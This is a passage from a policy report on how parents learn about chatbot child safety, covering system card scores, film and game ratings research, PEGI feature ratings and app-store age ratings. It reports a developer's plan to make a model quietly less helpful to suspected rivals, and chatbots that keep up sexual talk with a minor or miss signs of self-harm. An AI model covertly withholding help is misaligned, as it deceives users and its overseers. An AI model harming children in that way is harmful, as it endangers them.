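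Anthropic's June 30, 2026 card has a section of about three pages on child safety, followed by sections on suicide and self-harm and on disordered eating. The summaries at the front of Anthropic's cards give general judgments instead of rates. In the summary for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports "room for improvement in some areas of child safety" and some worsening in replies about suicide and self-harm. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model's child safety performance as comparable to that of Opus 4.8. To make use of terms like "comparable" or "meets our threshold," a reader has to know how the older model did or where the company set the threshold.

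### Reading one score step by step

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 0.808 for eating disorders means that about 19 in every 100 of its test replies on the topic fell short of OpenAI's standards for teenagers. Parents and those advising them would need more information before using this figure.

OpenAI tested some of the most difficult examples from real use, including attempts to get round the rules, and warns that the results don't estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use. The risk for a teenager who asks for a pasta recipe is far below 19%.

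OpenAI has published estimates for ordinary use, though not for teenagers. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and used an automatic grader to count violations. It forecast that about 0.02% of replies would break its mental health rules. But that figure averages over users of all ages and every topic. A parent wants to know how often the chatbot responds badly when a teenager brings up food or weight, and that rate is probably between 0.02% and 19%.

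OpenAI doesn't state how many conversations it used. With 50 conversations, the 95% interval around 0.808 would run from about 0.68 to 0.89, and with 1,000 it would run from about 0.78 to 0.83. This matters because OpenAI also writes that it observed no statistically significant differences from the earlier models on the teen tests. If each model faced the same number of separate conversations, the rise from 0.635 to 0.808 would be insignificant on a standard test only with about 50 or fewer conversations per model. Either the set was very small or OpenAI's statement about significance doesn't apply to this category, and a reader can't tell which.

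The failure rate fell by nearly half, from 36.5% with the June model to 19.2%. Some of that gain may come from the choice of test cases. OpenAI builds its hard test sets around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and if it did so here, the June model started at a disadvantage. Parents also can't use the score to rank ChatGPT against Gemini or Claude, because another company would use different conversations and rules. OpenAI cautions against comparing its new scores even with those in its own earlier cards.

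The score applies to one version of one model at its lowest reasoning setting, where it spends the least time working through an answer. The teen standards apply in ChatGPT when OpenAI knows or predicts that the user is under 18, so they may not protect a child who uses a parent's account. Versions also change quickly. In 2025, OpenAI used a new test for unhealthy emotional dependence to compare the August 15 version of ChatGPT's default model with its October 3 replacement. According to OpenAI, the score on that test rose from 0.507 to 0.976, but parents saw the same product name for both versions.

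A careful reader can conclude that in August 2026 the model behind ChatGPT still broke OpenAI's own rules for teenagers in about one in five hard test cases about eating disorders. That is a good reason for parents of a child with an eating disorder not to let the chatbot replace a clinician, but other parents learn little from it.

### The same model in a toy, a tutor or a companion

Anthropic's June card shows how a child safety fix can be limited to one product. Anthropic addressed most of the weaknesses in child safety and self-harm by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chatbot site. A system prompt is a set of instructions that an operator gives a model before the user's first message. The company was still working on a fix in the model itself for later releases. A toy maker that uses the same model writes its own system prompt, so the toy doesn't get the claude.ai fix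 unless the maker adds similar instructions.

Several of OpenAI's protections are also part of ChatGPT, not the model. OpenAI limits the sensitive content that teenagers see in ChatGPT, reminds them to take breaks, gives parents controls, and uses an extra filter to catch graphic erotic text. It runs its general safety tests without such safeguards. The scores may therefore make ChatGPT look less safe than it is, but they may better reflect how an app built on the same model behaves without its own filters.

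Even one developer can sell the same model as two products. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. If adults with different jobs need separate safeguards, one card probably can't describe both a homework app and a talking toy.

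An operator can make a model's behaviour safer or riskier. A tutoring app may instruct the model to stick to schoolwork. A companion app may tell it to play a devoted friend, and the app's memory may let that friendship continue for months. *SAFE-Teen* showed with its teen prompt that instructions can make a large difference.

The operator may not publish its own card. To find the developer's card, a parent then needs to know which model the product uses, and the model's name may not be printed on the box. Most entries on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page are listed by model name, such as "GPT-Live-1.1" and "GPT-6 Luna", so a parent who knows only the toy's name can't tell which entry applies.

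Suppose the developer of the model inside the example tutor reports a score of 0.98 for teenagers and self-harm (all figures are invented). The tutor's operator can't tell parents that the tutor is "98% safe", because the score is based on how many replies broke the developer's policy on its own hard cases. In a separate test, the operator counted replies that didn't point the user to help, and found 3%. A kind reply that doesn't point to help could pass the developer's test and fail the operator's. The operator should give parents its own figure, and put the model's name and version, the date of testing, and a description of the tutor's instructions, filters and memory in a technical document for reviewers.

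### Shorter cards tested with lay readers

Bogucka and colleagues tested whether a simpler document works better for people without technical training. They first collected 14 design patterns from earlier research, such as icons, charts and traffic-light colours. Twelve people in three focus groups then sketched cards for an imaginary system that finds crime hotspots from security cameras. The resulting Impact Assessment Card lists the system's purpose, its risk level under EU law, its benefits, its risks and the measures against them, and where to report a problem.

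In the main experiment, Bogucka and colleagues gave 235 people either the card or a full impact assessment report and asked them to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. The participants were AI developers, compliance experts and a sample of the public that matched the US population by age, sex and race. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails, and the public liked the card most.

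This is good evidence that a short card can be more useful than a long report to a reader with a task, but it is weaker evidence about parents. The researchers gave people a document and a reason to read it, whereas a parent has to come across a disclosure and decide it is worth reading. Writing a better email also doesn't show that someone would choose better settings for an 11-year-old. The design reflects an unusual group, too. Only four of the twelve people in the focus groups took part as ordinary members of the public, and recruitment began with a mailing list at Nokia Bell Labs, a corporate research laboratory.

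Other experiments that Bogucka and colleagues review had similar results. Bracamonte and colleagues showed non-experts short and long versions of an AI model card, and readers found the long version harder to understand. But the short version slightly lowered their trust in the AI, which a company might see as a reason to publish more text. For a parent, lower trust is a problem only if the product deserves more, so a test of a card should check whether readers' trust matches the product's record. Shen and colleagues improved lay readers' understanding of a table of a model's right and wrong decisions by putting the terms in context and using flow charts to show the order in which to read the figures, rather than simply shortening the table.

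### Who reads the cards for parents

Developers can fairly say that they write model cards and system cards for experts. A card that explained everything to parents would serve security researchers badly, and parents would probably still not read it. Cards are easier to defend as a source for other people who inform parents.

Outside readers examine these documents quickly and closely. On page 13 of the card for Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed a plan to make the model quietly less helpful to people who seemed to be developing rival AI systems. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the passage caused an immediate outcry and that one researcher called it "appalling". Willison had quoted the passage on his blog by June 10, 2026, the day after the card's date. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed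 the new card's sections within two days in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

These readers follow their own interests, though. The outcry concerned AI developers, and much of Mowshowitz's review covers biological threats, hacking and the model's autonomy. A fall in a teen self-harm score could pass without comment unless a children's charity, a paediatrician or a reporter on family matters looks for it. Such readers could do more with a card that gave the number of test conversations, the rule the graders applied, a few sample failures, and the scores with and without the teen protections. Auditors with access to the company could check the conversations behind the scores, which no outside reviewer can do from the card alone.

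Anyone who gives parents a figure from one of these cards should include the figure's date and check the card later for corrections. For example, OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, and corrected its scores for answers to health questions on September 22, after finding that it had set up the tests wrongly.

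## What film, television and game ratings show

Many parents have used age ratings for most of their lives but would never read a system card. An age rating gives the minimum suggested or permitted age, and a content descriptor beside it gives the reason, such as violence. App stores now put age ratings on chatbots too. The systems for films, television and games are much older, and researchers have compared their ratings with the content, with parents' judgement and with ratings from earlier years.

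### Who decides, and on what evidence

The US film ratings board belongs to the Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the large studios, and has rated films since 1968. Its raters are parents who had a child aged 5 to 15 when they joined. They watch each film in full and choose the rating they think most American parents would give it, according to the Motion Picture Association's *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026). The filmmaker can appeal. The ratings run from G (for everyone) through PG, PG-13 and R to NC-17 (adults only). PG-13 warns parents that some material may be inappropriate for pre-teenagers.

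US television networks rate their own programmes. *Joint Comments* (2026), a filing by the trade groups Motion Picture Association, National Association of Broadcasters and NCTA, describes the process. Network staff discuss a likely rating during production and decide it when each finished episode arrives, so two episodes of one series can have different ratings. The network encodes the rating in the broadcast. The V-chip, a component of every sizeable television set built since January 2000, reads the code and blocks programmes with ratings a parent has ruled out. Blocking TV-PG also blocks the stricter TV-14 and TV-MA.

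A monitoring board hears complaints about television ratings, but up to 18 of its 24 members come from the industry. Its spot checks have led to about two changes a year since 2020. Trade groups see this as a sign of consistency, though it could also mean the checks are light. In April 2026 the FCC, the US communications regulator, asked for public comment on the accuracy and oversight of the ratings.

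Games are harder to examine because what appears on screen depends on the player. In most of Europe, publishers use PEGI, the Pan-European age-rating system. For a boxed game, the publisher answers a questionnaire and sends in footage, then an examiner plays the game. AskAboutGames' *PEGI Ratings Offer Parents Much More Than Age Limits* reports that this examination takes 4 to 10 working days. In the United States, raters at the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) work mainly from the publisher's answers and footage.

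Examiners can't play every downloadable game. PEGI once issued about 1,500 licences a year and now issues about that many a day, according to *Online meeting with PEGI* (2026), notes from Better Internet for Kids, a European online-safety programme. Developers of downloadable games fill in an online form that automatically produces ratings for several countries. A journalist who tried the form for TechRadar's *The secret world of video game age ratings and banning games* received a PEGI 12 and ratings for other countries after answering the last question.

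| System | Who decides | Evidence | Who pays | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US film board | A panel of parents | The whole film | Film companies, through fees | Cinemas and shops, voluntarily |
| US television | The network | Each finished episode | The network | Parents, through the V-chip; a mostly industry board hears complaints |
| ESRB | Its own raters, or an online form for many downloads | The publisher's answers and footage | Publishers | Shops and online stores, voluntarily; the ESRB can penalise publishers |
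| PEGI | Dutch and British examiners, or an online form for many downloads | The publisher's answers, footage and play | Publishers | PEGI, by contract with publishers; the law, in some countries |

The industry funds all four rating systems. A company can lose customers over a strict rating, so each system needs some protection against leniency. The film board has the most direct protection, because its raters watch the whole film and don't work for the studio that made it. An operator that grades its own chatbot is rating its own product, as a television network does, but unlike the network, it has no finished work to review.

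### Ratings against content and parents' judgement

*A Validity Test of Movie, Television, and Video-Game Ratings* (Walsh and Gentile, 2001) compared industry ratings with the views of 55 trained adults, nearly all parents or grandparents. Panels of at least five judged 276 films, 253 television programmes and 166 games. For each age group, a panel gave a product a green light (appropriate), yellow light (use caution) or red light (not recommended).

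The panels largely agreed with the industry about what was unsuitable for children, but disagreed with it most about material for teenagers. For ages 13 to 17, they gave green lights to 60% of PG-13 films, 43% of T (Teen) games and only 15% of TV-14 programmes. They gave red lights to half of the TV-14 programmes. Violence accounted for most of the disagreement.

Similar labels also meant different things in different media. For ages 8 to 12, the panels gave a red light to 8% of PG films but 38% of TV-PG programmes. A parent who assumed that TV-PG meant the same as PG would therefore have misjudged television.

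The test was somewhat harsh on the industry. Walsh and Gentile treated a rating as fully valid only if every PG-13 film got a green light for teenagers, although PG-13 is itself a warning. They also judged TV-14 programmes against a standard for an age group that included 13-year-olds. Their raters answered newspaper advertisements, so they weren't a random sample of parents. However, in a separate random survey of 600 households, 87% of parents agreed with the ratings the method produced.

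Content descriptors are easier to check, because a researcher can see whether the named content is there. Haninger and Thompson (2004), in *Content and Ratings of Teen-Rated Video Games*, played a random sample of 81 T-rated games for at least an hour each. In 39 of them (48%), they found content that could have warranted a descriptor but had none on the box. Twelve games depicted alcohol, tobacco or other drugs, but only one had a matching descriptor. In seven games, the researchers didn't find content that a descriptor named, though it may have appeared later in the game. A later study of games for older players, reported by Harvard University (2006), found unlisted content in 81% of the sample.

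Even incomplete descriptors can be more useful than the age rating. *Motion Picture Ratings Fail to Distinguish Violent Content* (2005) describes UCLA research on the 100 top-grossing films of 1994. *The Jungle Book*, rated PG, contained about as much violence as *True Lies*, rated R. According to Rauh's report for a general audience, the researchers found that the descriptors indicated violent content better than the ratings did.

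The Motion Picture Association's *American Parents’ Views on Movie Ratings* (2026) reports that 83% of 1,502 US parents surveyed in November 2025 agreed that film ratings were accurate. But in a 2011 study, described in Iowa State University's *Parents prefer media content ratings system in national study*, only 5% to 6% of parents called the ratings for any medium "always accurate". Much of this gap probably comes from the different questions, since a parent can find ratings accurate in general and still remember an exception. The film board also commissioned the 2025 survey, which included only parents who had recently watched a film.

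Parents in the 2025 survey who disagreed with a rating usually wanted a stricter one. About 15% had seen a film in the past year that they thought was wrongly rated. Of those parents, 72% called a rating too soft and 12% called one too harsh.

Douglas Gentile, who led the 2011 study, argues that all age-based ratings must be invalid because parents don't agree on the age at which a given kind of content becomes acceptable. This goes too far, because a parent who knows that PG-13 films are usually a little strong for their family can adjust for it, as long as the board is consistent. But parents' disagreement is a good reason to print the facts beside the age. Parents of two 11-year-olds may want different things from the example tutor, and neither can decide from "suitable from 11" alone.

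### Standards that loosen over time

In *Violence, Sex, and Profanity in Films*, Thompson and Yokota tested whether ratings of films released in the United States stayed consistent from 1992 to 2003. They compared films with the same rating across the years, using scores for violence, sex and profanity from two independent review services for parents. The scores rose significantly, so a film with a given rating tended to contain more of this material in 2003 than one with the same rating a decade earlier.

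Thompson and Yokota's result depends on the review services having kept their standards steady, because stricter reviewing would have made the films seem to get worse. Research on gun violence is consistent with their result, though. Movie Mom's *Does PG-13 Mean Anything Anymore?* reports that a researcher named Romer found that gun violence in PG-13 films had tripled since 1985 and that by 2012 it exceeded the level in R films.

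Raters may get used to what they watch. *Have LEGO Products Become More Violent?*, a study of toys, suggests that panels of parents can become desensitised as media violence increases. The film board could reply that it aims to reflect what most parents think, so its standards should change when parents' views do. Such ratings are useful to a parent with typical views today, but they can't show whether films have become milder or harsher.

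Chatbot graders could drift in the same way after reading thousands of bad replies. The example tutor's operator could check by mixing some of last year's conversations, unmarked, into this year's batch. If graders now pass replies that they failed a year ago, a lower failure rate may be due to more lenient grading rather than a better tutor.

### Use by parents and appeal to children

Most parents know the main ratings, but far fewer always follow them. In a European survey presented by PEGI (2026), 79% of 5,114 parents whose children played games recognised the PEGI icons. Of those who did, 50% always followed the ratings when buying games for their children, 25% had used them but didn't always follow them, and 17% didn't use them. So about 40% of all the parents surveyed said they always followed the ratings. The parents reported their own behaviour, so the true share may be lower.

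Parents have used film ratings more than game or television ratings. Walsh and Gentile cite an early survey in which 69% of parents always used ratings to choose films, 25% to choose games and 15% to choose television programmes. In the 2011 study, 48% regularly used film ratings, 34% game ratings and 31% television ratings. Film ratings led partly because parents had grown up with them. Seeing a film is also a single decision, and a parent often pays for it. A child may watch television every day without asking permission, and chatbots are much closer to television in this respect.

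Controls that act on a rating don't help parents who never find them. In a 2007 survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a US health research charity, only 16% of parents had ever used the V-chip, seven years after it became compulsory in new televisions.

Shops and cinemas did better at checking ages. In 2013, the US Federal Trade Commission reported that when it sent unaccompanied teenagers aged 13 to 16 to buy restricted products, 13% managed to buy an M (Mature) game and 24% a ticket to an R film. No law required these companies to comply, and the US Supreme Court had struck down a state's restrictions on selling violent games to minors in 2011. But a shop assistant can turn a child away at the till, and usually nobody is there to do that when a child opens a free chatbot.

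A restrictive label may also make a product more attractive to the children it is meant to keep away. In a Dutch experiment published in 2009, Nije Bijvank, Konijn and colleagues gave 310 children and teenagers aged 7 to 17 descriptions of invented games. Participants, even the youngest, wanted to play a game more when it had a higher age label or a violence label. However, they were only rating games on paper, and no parent was involved who could say no.

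Thompson and Yokota reviewed earlier work on whether ratings change people's interest and describe the findings as inconsistent, with some sign that the effect varies with age. They also found that PG-13 and R films earned more when the stated reasons for the rating included violence, but audiences may have wanted the violence and ignored the label. On this evidence, an operator should give parents a serious warning even if it might tempt some children, but should put it where parents make their decision and not show it as a badge inside the child's app.

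### PEGI starts to rate features

Until 2026, PEGI based its age ratings on what a game showed, such as violence or sex. The law firm Bird & Bird explains that a game selling loot boxes (packs that a player pays for without knowing what is inside) carried a descriptor, but its age rating didn't change. Parents were more worried about screen time and spending than about content, according to notes from Better Internet for Kids.

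PEGI announced new criteria in March 2026 and has applied them to newly submitted games since June 1. They cover how a game makes money, brings players back and lets strangers talk to them.

| Feature of the game | Youngest age |
|---|---|
| Rewards for returning, such as daily quests | 7 |
| Loss of status or items for not returning | 12 |
| Offers limited by time or quantity | 12, or 7 if spending is off by default |
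| Paid random items, such as loot boxes | 16, and in some cases 18 |
| Open communication with no way to block or report others | 18 |
| Tradable blockchain items that a player needs in order to play | 18 |

At first, PEGI was going to re-rate existing games only if an update to their content justified it, according to the law firm Reed Smith. PEGI then decided to reclassify some of them from October 1. In the third week of October, the UK's Games Rating Authority began giving a 16 rating to digital-only games that sold random items and had been rated 3, 7 or 12, according to VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026). The affected games included Pokémon Go and Mario Kart Tour. The football series now called EA Sports FC had always been rated 3, according to Raisbeck's *FC 27 age rating explained* (2026).

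PEGI didn't re-rate many older games sold on disc because a newer edition usually replaces them, whereas an online game can run for years and change throughout. It could raise the ratings of games with loot boxes because it had clear information about which games sold them. It had no such information about games that pressure children to return, so it couldn't re-rate those in the same way. Anyone re-rating chatbots would need similar information, such as which products remember earlier conversations or message a child who has stopped replying.

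PEGI chose 16 even though academics had told it there was no hard evidence that loot boxes cause harm or lead to gambling. That is defensible as a precaution, but a parent might take the number for a measured risk. The ESRB still rates the latest football game E for Everyone, according to PC Gamer's *EA Sports FC 27 gets a PEGI 16 rating in Europe*. European and American parents see very different ages on the same game because the two bodies base their ratings on different things. The descriptor "paid random items" explains the 16, but a parent who sees only the number could easily assume that the game had become violent.

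When ratings depend on a product's features, companies can get a lower age rating by changing the product. Suppose the example tutor awards badges for daily practice and takes them away after a missed day. Under PEGI's rule for games, the tutor would get a 12, which would exclude its 11-year-old users. If it let children keep their badges, the rating would fall to 7. Companies don't necessarily make such changes, though. The German ratings body introduced similar rules before PEGI did and gave lower ratings to games with spending switched off by default, but only one game qualified in two years.

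### From a finished film to a chatbot

The film board's panel can watch a finished film once and rate it for everyone, because every child will see the same scenes. This method already works less well for games. Live Science's *Sex, Violence & Gore* points out that games can have hidden areas and that players can download changes after the rating.

A rater cannot review everything a chatbot will say, because it composes each reply for a particular child and its operator can change the model overnight. If the example tutor's 10,000 users each asked 80 questions a month, it would write 800,000 answers a month (figures invented), and nobody would read most of them before the child did. A rater can only sample conversations and estimate failure rates. Software could rate each reply before the child sees it, much as a television network rates each episode. Those ratings would depend on the software's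 accuracy, and the filters that Kong tested missed about half of the unsafe education prompts.

Meta tried to apply a film rating to Instagram and its AI. On October 14, 2025, it announced that Instagram accounts for users under 18 would be "guided by the PG-13 rating". The corrected text of *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025) says Meta's AIs should not give teenagers replies that would "feel out of place" in a film for that age group.

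The Motion Picture Association objected the same day to Meta's description of Instagram teen accounts as PG-13, and sent a cease-and-desist letter two weeks later. The letter called the comparison "literally false and highly misleading", according to Engadget's *Meta will "substantially reduce" describing Instagram teen accounts as PG-13*. In December, Meta changed its wording to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+".

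Meta and the association settled on March 31, 2026. Meta agreed to substantially reduce its references to PG-13 from April 15 and to add a disclaimer that the association neither rates nor endorses anything on Instagram. Meta kept the settings and in April extended them to more countries under the "13+" wording, as described in its *Instagram Expands Teen Accounts Inspired by 13+ Content Ratings* (2026). The terms the association published restrict what Meta may call its settings but don't require anyone to test whether the posts or AI replies meet the film standard.

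Techdirt's *Meta Caves To The MPAA Over Instagram's Use Of 'PG-13'* calls the dispute silly, since parents know roughly what PG-13 means and the comparison made some sense as shorthand. In a survey that Meta commissioned, 90% of US parents of teenagers said the new settings would make it easier to understand what their child was likely to see. But Meta didn't report checking that expectation against what the children then saw.

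Meta asked parents to judge real posts. In September 2025, fewer than 2% of the posts recommended to teenagers were considered inappropriate by most parents. This is useful evidence, although a post that 45% of parents objected to wouldn't count towards the 2%. It also can't be applied to AI replies, which, unlike posts, can differ for each user.

Meta adopted the film board's criteria for its AI, but not the board's practice of having a panel watch the whole film. The product also changed so quickly that any rating of its AI characters would have lasted about three months. In January 2026, Meta paused teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it built a new version, according to an update to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025).

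The film criteria also miss much of what goes wrong with chatbots. Film boards judge what a film depicts, but a child talking to a chatbot takes part in what happens. A romance that is harmless between two characters in a PG-13 film is a failure between a chatbot's character and a 13-year-old. A chatbot can also miss hints of self-harm, flatter a child or coach the child to get closer to an adult without any violence, nudity or strong language. In the example tutor's tests, 18 replies to children who mentioned self-harm did not direct them to help (figures invented), and every one could appear in a PG-13 film without changing the film's rating.

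## App-store age ratings applied to chatbots

Apple and Google set a chatbot's age rating by asking its developer about the app and applying fixed rules to the answers, because app stores, like film boards, can't review a chatbot's replies in advance. The age a parent sees therefore depends mainly on what the developer declared.

### From a questionnaire to an age

To list an app in Apple's App Store, a developer fills in a questionnaire about the app's features, such as open web access, and its sensitive content, such as violence. The developer states whether the app has each one and, for most sensitive content, whether it appears infrequently or frequently. Apple matches each answer to an age using the rules in its *Age ratings values and definitions*, and the highest age becomes the rating. A developer can raise the rating but not lower it, according to AppleInsider's *App Store developers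 must now provide more age rating details*.

These answers are among the most relevant to a chatbot:

| Developer's answer | Apple's rating |
|---|---|
| Users can message one another | 4+ |
| Health and wellness topics; infrequent mature or suggestive themes | 9+ |
| Infrequent medical or treatment information; infrequent references to alcohol, tobacco or drugs | 13+ |
| Frequent medical or treatment information; frequent mature or suggestive themes; unrestricted web access | 16+ |
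| Romantic or sexual exchanges with a virtual companion; frequent references to alcohol, tobacco or drugs | 18+ |

Apple's definitions give no number at which "infrequent" becomes "frequent", so developers have to judge this for themselves.

Google Play uses a form from the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), through which PEGI, the ESRB and other bodies rate digital products. Under Google's *Content rating requirements for apps, games, and the ads served on both*, the developer picks a category for the app, answers the questions and sees the calculated ratings on a summary page. A developer who thinks the ratings are wrong can fill in the form again before submitting them. Each rating body applies its own logic to the same answers, so the age rating can differ between countries. A rating body can later change a rating after a review, and Google may remove an app whose developer misrepresented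 its content.

Google requires a new questionnaire when an update would change the answers. Whether an update does so is harder to judge for a chatbot than for a game, because a new model can change how often sensitive content appears without adding any feature. The operator has to retest the chatbot to know whether its old answers are still correct.

Google explains on its page for parents that an age rating describes the maturity of an app's content, not whether the developer designed the app for that age. PEGI has a "parental guidance" icon for apps whose content it can't classify beforehand, such as streaming services. A chatbot seems to fit that description, but the icon doesn't give parents an age rating.

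### Two changes for AI

In July 2025, Apple replaced its 12+ and 17+ ratings with 13+, 16+ and 18+. According to Mendes, in *Apple rolls out new App Store age ratings and developer requirements*, Apple also told developers to count all features, "including AI assistants and chatbot functionality", when judging how often sensitive content appears. A developer's answers must therefore cover what its chatbot writes as well as the text and pictures the developer made itself.

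Apple first converted existing ratings using developers' old answers, according to MacRumors' *Apple Overhauls App Store Age Ratings*. Developers then had until January 31, 2026, to complete the new questionnaire, or Apple would block their updates. An app whose developer had stopped updating it could presumably keep a rating based on the old answers.

The other change, which Apple announced in "Upcoming: New age rating content descriptors in App Store Connect", concerns companion chatbots. Since November 16, 2026, the questionnaire has included a question about "Dating and Relationships". This covers dating apps and any virtual companion that engages the user in sexual or romantic content, whether a person scripted the words or a model generated them. These apps are rated at least 18+. Developers must answer the question when they submit an update or change their questionnaire, and must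 do so for all apps by January 12, 2027. Until then, a companion app may still show an age rating based on the earlier questions.

Apple's 18+ rule applies even if romance is only one part of an app, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026). It is less clear whether the rule covers a general assistant that produces romantic talk its developer tried to prevent. The definition refers to "features", and a developer could argue that this word doesn't include unintended behavior.

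The rule also leaves out companions that are only friends, although much of what encourages dependence isn't romantic. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five leading companion apps from Google Play in *Playing Games with My Heart*. All five had a highly human-like design and many "dark patterns", meaning interface choices that benefit the designer at the user's expense. Replika's character keeps a diary, which suggests that it goes on living while the app is closed. A companion app could avoid the 18+ rating by dropping the romance, even if it kept such a diary.

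In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on AI companions, some users objected that age restrictions treated sexual risk as the only issue and removed emotional and creative support. One had used an app to manage their mental health and lost access as a minor. But another described a chatbot that continued using sexual language after the user said they were underage, and failures like that justify a strict limit. These accounts support giving existing users notice and an alternative more than lowering the age limit.

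### The example tutor's rating

To answer Apple's questions, the operator of the example tutor reads a sample of 2,000 of the tutor's replies to children (all figures are invented). The relevant answers are below.

| Apple's descriptor | What the operator finds | Answer | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging and chat | Children talk to the tutor but not to one another | No | None |
| Parental controls | Parents can switch off open-ended chat | Yes | 4+ |
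| Mature or suggestive themes | 40 replies about wars and crimes, mostly for history homework | Infrequent | 9+ |
| Alcohol, tobacco or drug references | 12 replies, mostly for science homework | Infrequent | 13+ |
| Medical or treatment information | 6 replies about managing conditions such as asthma | Infrequent | 13+ |
| Dating and relationships | No romantic or sexual exchanges | No | None |

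The tutor gets a 13+ rating, although its operator designed it for children aged 11 to 13. "Messaging and chat" doesn't apply because Apple defines it as users communicating with one another. Even if it did apply, it would only lead to a 4+ rating.

The rating depends heavily on the word "infrequent". A class spending a term on the world wars might ask about little else, and an operator that called those themes "frequent" would get a 16+. The operator could lower the rating to 9+ by making the tutor refuse all questions about drugs and medicine. But a child who asked how many painkillers are dangerous would get the kind of refusal that the practitioners interviewed by Cha and colleagues warned against.

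No descriptor covers the tutor's most serious fault, which is that it sometimes fails to direct a child to help when the child mentions self-harm. Apple lists psychological trauma as an example of a mature theme, so a developer might count conversations about self-harm as a mature theme, but the rating doesn't depend on how well the tutor responds and would still be 13+ if it failed every time. There are also no questions about wrong answers, flattery or emotional dependence.

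The operator can't do the same calculation for Google Play, because the store publishes a description of each age rating but not the formula that turns answers into ages. The descriptions mainly concern violence, sex, language, drugs and gambling, so a text-only homework tutor might well get the lowest rating. A family with an iPad and an Android phone could then see the same tutor rated 13+ on the iPad and 3+ on the phone.

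### Store ratings and companies' own age limits

Companies set a minimum age for having an account, often with privacy law in mind, while app stores rate an app's content. The table compares some companies' minimum ages with the ages that Apple's rules would produce. The ages in the last column come from applying those rules, not from the apps' current store ratings.

| Product | Company's own limit | Result under Apple's rules |
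|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13 | At least 13+ if it gives medical guidance, and at least 16+ if it does so frequently |
| Gemini | Under-13s can use it through Family Link | The same as for ChatGPT |
| Character.AI | 13, or 16 in Europe; no open-ended chat with characters under 18 | 18+ if its characters engage users in romantic exchanges |
| Siri AI | 13 | None needed, because it comes with the device's software |

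*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of Character.AI's young users, describes the company's limits as weakly enforced, since a child can sign up with a false age. In early November, Apple had not confirmed what rating Character.AI or Replika would receive under the new rule, according to Tech Times UK.

The table also shows how an honest rating can confuse parents. If OpenAI judged that ChatGPT frequently gives medical guidance, the store would rate it at least 16+, even though OpenAI offers it from age 13. A parent might then think that OpenAI was ignoring a safety limit, when the rating was higher only because Apple's rule covers answers to health questions.

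Apps other than chatbots also have conflicting age limits. *QwenSafe* (Denipitiyage, Seneviratne and Seneviratne, 2026) reports that a 2022 review by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that ratings often differed between Apple's store, Google's store and an app's own terms. Google Play rated YouTube, Kik and other apps "Teen", while Apple rated them 17+. In July 2026, US Senator Jon Ossoff asked Apple and Google how they deal with differences between an app's rating and the minimum age in its terms. A disclosure should print both ages, explain what each one means and give the date its author checked them.

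### How accurate developers' answers are

Most evidence on the accuracy of age ratings comes from games, where researchers can compare a rating with pictures and descriptions. In *Detecting Content Rating Violations in Android Applications* (2025), Denipitiyage, Silva and colleagues trained software to predict the ratings of games on Google Play in Australia. They then manually checked 350 games whose predicted rating was at least two levels stricter than the displayed rating. The displayed rating looked too low for 62 of these (17.7%). Some of the games rated suitable for everyone featured gambling, guns or drugs.

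The 17.7% covers only games already under suspicion, so the share among all games is probably much lower. The researchers also judged the games from their store pages, without playing them. But Google later removed 14 of the 62 games, and the ratings of another 20 rose, which suggests that many of the suspicions were right. Human review didn't prevent all errors either, since nine apps with Google's "Teacher Approved" badge also looked unsuitable for children.

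*Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) found that 71 of 100 popular Google Play games with loot boxes lacked the label disclosing them. IARC required the label only for games submitted after February 2022, so many older games could legitimately go without it. Either way, parents couldn't tell from a missing label whether a game had loot boxes. The same problem could arise with chatbots that are already in app stores when a new question is added to the rating questionnaire.

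Other widely quoted figures are weaker evidence. *Not Seen, Not Heard in the Digital World!* (2023) found that five rating authorities gave inconsistent ratings to 19.25% of 9,453 Google Play apps, but the authorities may apply different standards. Senator Ossoff's *Letter to Google re app age limits* (2026) cites a claim by the Digital Childhood Institute, a campaign group, that 90% of Google's apps have the lowest rating, but many apps are calculators, maps and other tools that deserve it. The senator's *Letter to Apple re app age limits* (2026) cites a more worrying result. Within 24 hours, researchers found about 200 inappropriate apps with children's ratings in Apple's store.

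None of these studies measured the accuracy of chatbots' ratings. Screenshots can show a gun in a game but not what a chatbot writes after twenty messages, so an outside check would need test conversations like those used to find failure rates. Developers need such tests too, and some may unintentionally give wrong answers because they haven't measured how often their chatbot produces sensitive content.

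### A rating at the point of download

Despite these faults, store ratings have an advantage over most disclosures because parents can see them on the page where they decide whether to install an app. A parent can read one in a second and act on it by not installing the app.

Parents can also have the device enforce the rating. When a parent sets an age limit, Apple hides apps rated above it in several parts of the App Store (Apple, 2025). If the child asks for one, the parent can grant an exception through Ask to Buy and withdraw it later. On Google Play, a limit also hides apps that have no rating. In the UK, the European Economic Area and four other countries, Google blocks users it has determined to be minors from getting 18+ apps, even if their parents have never opened the settings. Blocking by default may matter more than better wording, since few parents ever used the V-chip to block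 television programs.

But automatic enforcement makes rating errors more harmful. In early 2024, Apple's rating for YouTube fell from 17+ to 12+ without a clear explanation, according to an expert group that Ossoff's letter cites. Families who had relied on a 17+ block lost it. A rating that is too high can also cause problems. The parent of an 11-year-old might sensibly set the limit at 9+, since Apple's next step is 13+. That limit would block the example tutor, and the child might use a general assistant in a web browser instead.

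### Websites, toys and chatbots inside other apps

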